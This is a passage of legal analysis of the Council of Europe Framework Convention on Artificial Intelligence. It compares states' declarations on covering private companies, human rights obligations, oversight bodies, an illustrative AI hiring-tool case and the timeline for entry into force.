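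Under Article 27(2) of the convention, Parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with one another, provided that they respect the convention's object and purpose and apply it fully towards other Parties. No EU member is taking part, so the rule has no effect for now. That could change if Bosnia, which has ratified the convention and is a candidate for EU membership, joins the EU. It would then be both a Party and a member state, with its own declaration alongside the EU's. The article also extends the same treatment to other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which could matter for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

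The decision also gives the Commission little freedom to act alone. Each member state may send a representative with the EU delegation, the Council must take part in forming every position, and the Commission must stay out of any discussion of national security.

### The signatories without a declaration

Bosnia aside, 17 signatories had signed without declaring anything by late October 2026, as Article 3 allows.

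All five governments that resisted full coverage of companies in the negotiations are in this group. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the opening day, and Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. Their stance in the talks suggests that they would choose "other appropriate measures", most clearly for the United States. But a negotiating position from early 2024 is weak evidence of what a later government will declare, and signing does not commit them to either option.

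Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025, also without a declaration. It is in neither the EU nor the European Economic Area. Swiss firms that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the AI Act, but the Act does not protect a Swiss bank's customers in Zürich. If Switzerland chose direct application, it would have to find the necessary protections in its existing statutes or pass new ones. The United Kingdom is in the same position.

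Albania, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia are candidates for EU membership, like Ukraine and Bosnia, and must work towards the AI Act anyway. They could follow the EU and declare direct application through a national version of the Act. Ukraine chose the other option, although it is also a candidate.

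## Whether the choice of option changes what states must do

Norway and Ukraine have made different promises about private companies. How far their duties will differ in practice depends on the meaning of "other appropriate measures", which the convention does not define. The negotiating record is closed, so it cannot be used to clarify the phrase. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in April 2025 the CAI's secretariat declined a request for the preparatory papers, including the positions of individual states.

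### Three readings of the clause

On the most sceptical reading, "other appropriate measures" is a loophole, as the Parliamentary Assembly warned before ministers adopted the text. A state that chooses this option takes on none of the specific duties in Chapters II to VI with regard to companies. Paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report says that such a state need not pass new laws and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". The state is the first to judge what is appropriate, and Ukraine's declaration suggests that it need not describe its measures in advance. A government could therefore publish a code of conduct, invite companies to sign it and report that it had met its obligation.

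However, one can argue that both options impose the same basic duty. Each Party "shall address" private-sector risks in line with the convention's object and purpose, which under Article 1 is to make AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". That purpose is the same whichever option a state declares. A state whose measure leaves a serious risk unaddressed has failed in its duty, whatever it calls the measure. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that the convention imposes positive obligations to regulate private actors. These are duties to protect people from harm by others, including by acting before the harm occurs.

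A third view is that the options differ little because direct application requires little of states. Chapters II to VI mostly require states to "adopt or maintain measures", without specifying which ones. Even under direct application, the Council of Europe accepts guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures, so Norway could use many of the tools that Ukraine might choose. Stoyanova thinks that "other appropriate measures" seems to give states wider discretion, but finds the difference between the options "hard to clearly distinguish".

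That conclusion goes too far. Stoyanova draws it from the general wording of paragraph 29 and does not compare the options article by article. Yet the same study describes duties in Articles 14 and 16, such as documenting systems and monitoring their risks, that the duty to "address risks" does not spell out. The Council of Europe's comments on the remedies chapter also refer to "specific new obligations". The governments that threatened not to sign a treaty covering companies evidently thought these chapters would burden them.

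### The least a state must do

Paragraph 29 requires a state to do more than acknowledge risks, which is a higher minimum than the loophole reading suggests. The Council of Europe reads the duty as including "all of the concepts of Article 1", among them the rule that measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and likely the harm is. A state can leave music recommendations almost alone, but it needs stronger measures for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan.

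A state cannot match its measures to the risks without knowing them. The Council of Europe calls it "crucial" that each Party begin by assessing the risks in context, including imbalances of power between those who use AI and those affected by it. It also reads the duty as including co-operation with other Parties. A state that chooses other appropriate measures must therefore examine what its private sector is doing, have some measure in place that is proportionate to the risks, and work with the other Parties.

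Voluntary measures can form part of a state's efforts to meet its duty. Paragraph 29 permits them but does not establish that they will always be sufficient, and a voluntary code would be hard to defend as the only protection against a severe risk. Few governments would need to rely on one because their existing laws also count, and some states may already meet the duty without doing anything new.

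The minimum that states must do is still low. Each Party decides how to balance competing interests in a given sector and may take its national AI agenda into account. Other governments could credibly object only to an extreme choice, such as doing nothing about a well-known form of discrimination.

In paragraph 30 of the commentary, the drafters say they expect states that do not choose direct application to develop their approaches. This counts against the view that the options are equivalent, because there would be little reason to single out these states if they already had to do as much as the others. The expectation is not binding, but the rule on graduated measures has a similar effect, because a measure that suits the risks of 2027 may be too weak once companies use AI for more decisions.

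### What human rights law already requires

Every member of the Council of Europe is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require a state to protect people from private companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated an employee's right to private life because its courts had not adequately protected him when his private employer monitored his messages. Article 3(1)(b) forbids states to reduce such obligations, so Ukraine remains bound by all of them.

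These obligations have limits. The Council of Europe describes a state's duty to bring its law and practice into line with human rights as an "obligation of result". Stoyanova objects that the result cannot be the prevention of harm, since harm often occurs without putting a state in breach. Under human rights law, a state's responsibility depends on whether the authorities knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to act. A state is therefore not responsible every time a company's system discriminates, but it may be responsible if it leaves a known risk without reasonable safeguards.

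In one respect, existing law requires more of states than applying the convention directly would. Several of the convention's provisions on remedies and safeguards apply only where an AI system "significantly" affects human rights. Stoyanova points out that human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences too, although the procedure can be simpler.

The European Court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system when Stoyanova's article appeared in December 2025, so it is uncertain how the Court would apply these principles to AI. Stoyanova doubts that current human rights law can supply much detail and expects the convention's principles to help develop that law, since the Court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties. Judges might then use the principles in Chapter III to decide what Ukraine owes people harmed by companies, even though Ukraine did not choose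 to apply them to companies. But the Court might also give those principles less weight for a state that had made that choice.

The five signatories outside the Council of Europe are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. All five are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the UN committee that monitors it cannot issue binding judgments. Uruguay also accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but the United States does not. When the United States ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination, it refused any duty to regulate private conduct beyond what its own Constitution and laws required.

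*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duty to regulate AI, offers an argument that could apply to these countries. It accepts that human rights law has limited direct force against private developers, but holds that states must prevent threats to life whether public or private enterprises design the systems. This is a strong basis for regulating AI that could kill people, but it offers little to someone an AI system has rejected for a job or loan. The choice under Article 3 therefore matters more for a country like the United States than for Ukraine.

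### A hiring tool under three declarations

Suppose the convention is in force and a private employer uses an AI tool to score job applications. The tool rejects the lower-scoring half before anyone reads them. One rejected applicant suspects that it marked her down for her age. Her state's obligations in this case depend on the declaration it has made.

| | Worded like Norway's | Worded like the EU's | Worded like Ukraine's |
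|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Adequate transparency, suited to the risks of hiring | The same, mainly through the AI Act | No specific standard |
| Remedies | Records of the tool, enough information to contest the rejection, and an authority to complain to | The same, through the AI Act and other EU law | Whatever remedies its other human rights obligations require |
| Risk assessment | Assessment, monitoring and documentation throughout the tool's life, and testing where appropriate | The same, mainly through the AI Act | Measures proportionate to the risk, by a method of the state's choosing |

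Under Norway's wording, the state decides whether the tool could "significantly affect human rights" and so trigger the duties on records and information. The state would struggle to deny that it could, because the Council of Europe lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. The Council of Europe also suggests that transparency could mean listing the factors a system considers. If that list included the year applicants left school, the applicant would have some basis for a case. The state would have to weigh her interest against the employer's trade secrets, and it could ask small firms for less documentation.

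The EU's wording commits it to the same protection, but the AI Act provides that protection with exceptions and after a delay. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, and employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make such decisions. As Stoyanova explains, a listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A program that only put applications into a standard format might qualify for this exception, but the tool in this example would not because it profiles people, which always makes a listed system high-risk.

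Until those duties start in December 2027, the applicant would have to rely on other EU law. She would be better protected than the tenant whom a landlord's system marks down for age, because an EU directive from 2000, which the Council of the European Union lists among the relevant laws, bans age discrimination in employment. Data protection law also requires the employer to carry out an impact assessment for this kind of automated scoring. The AI Act will also require the tool's developer to manage its risks.

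The applicant's position is least certain under Ukraine's wording. The state must do something about biased hiring tools, since the Council of Europe describes the risk of bias in AI as "real and well-documented". A law against age discrimination that courts enforce might be enough. But she would have to show that age played a part, and the declaration does not guarantee her the information to do so. If the United States made the same declaration, it could likewise point to its federal laws against discrimination in hiring, which apply whether or not an employer uses AI. In many countries, the choice of option will probably have more effect on whether victims can discover discrimination than on whether it is illegal.

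### Who checks

Each Party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. This duty is in Article 26, outside Chapters II to VI, so it applies whichever option a state declares. The Council of Europe allows a state to use an existing regulator or even a unit within a government department, if the body is functionally independent.

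Stoyanova notes two weaknesses. The Council of Europe explains independence as distance from the executive and the legislature but does not mention distance from companies, which may help to write the technical standards for AI. The negotiators also weakened the article by dropping two provisions from the first draft of 2022, one for national supervisory authorities and one for a procedure that could lead to bans on AI systems. States that choose other appropriate measures face a further problem, because national bodies oversee the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a government relies on a voluntary code, its oversight body may have few binding rules to check.

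Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, so a government that relies on a voluntary code will have to explain it to other governments. The Conference will decide the format of these reports, and it will learn much more if it asks for evidence that measures work than if it accepts a list of policies.

The Conference can also discuss the effects of any declaration and recommend how Parties should interpret the convention. It could, for example, recommend that "other appropriate measures" always include a way for people to complain. The Council of Europe says that such recommendations are not binding but that Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference has no fixed schedule of meetings. Under the convention, the Secretary General must convene it "whenever necessary", and in any case when a majority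 of Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

If the EU gets the 27 votes it demands, it could control those recommendations. If the convention entered into force with five Parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. Even if every current signatory joined, it would hold 27 of 47, enough to win any simple majority vote alone. A government that wanted to keep "other appropriate measures" flexible would have good reason to resist the EU's demand, or to insist that the Conference make recommendations by consensus.

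No international court or arbitrator can hear a dispute between Parties about the convention unless both sides agree. Article 29 requires Parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference. The convention does not give individuals a right to complain to the Conference. The rejected applicant would have to use her national courts and, if her state belongs to the Council of Europe, could then go to the European Court of Human Rights. That court would decide whether the state had violated the European Convention, not whether it had honoured its declaration on AI.

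### When the first reports could fall due

None of this applies until the convention enters into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified, but the EU is not a Council of Europe member, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them by Council of Europe members. As EU countries are not joining separately, those two must come from the 18 other members outside the EU, 14 of which have signed. The third could come from a non-member such as Canada or Japan.

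The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last required ratification. Each state has two years from the date it becomes a Party to submit its first report. On 9 November 2026, the Council of Europe's list was still three ratifications short. If the last of these arrived before the end of that month, the convention would enter into force on 1 March 2027, and the first five Parties would have to report by 1 March 2029, the earliest possible deadline.

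On the earliest timetable, the Conference would have until 1 March 2028 to adopt its rules, leaving governments a year to write their reports in the agreed format. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, so the EU's first report could cover almost 15 months of experience with them.
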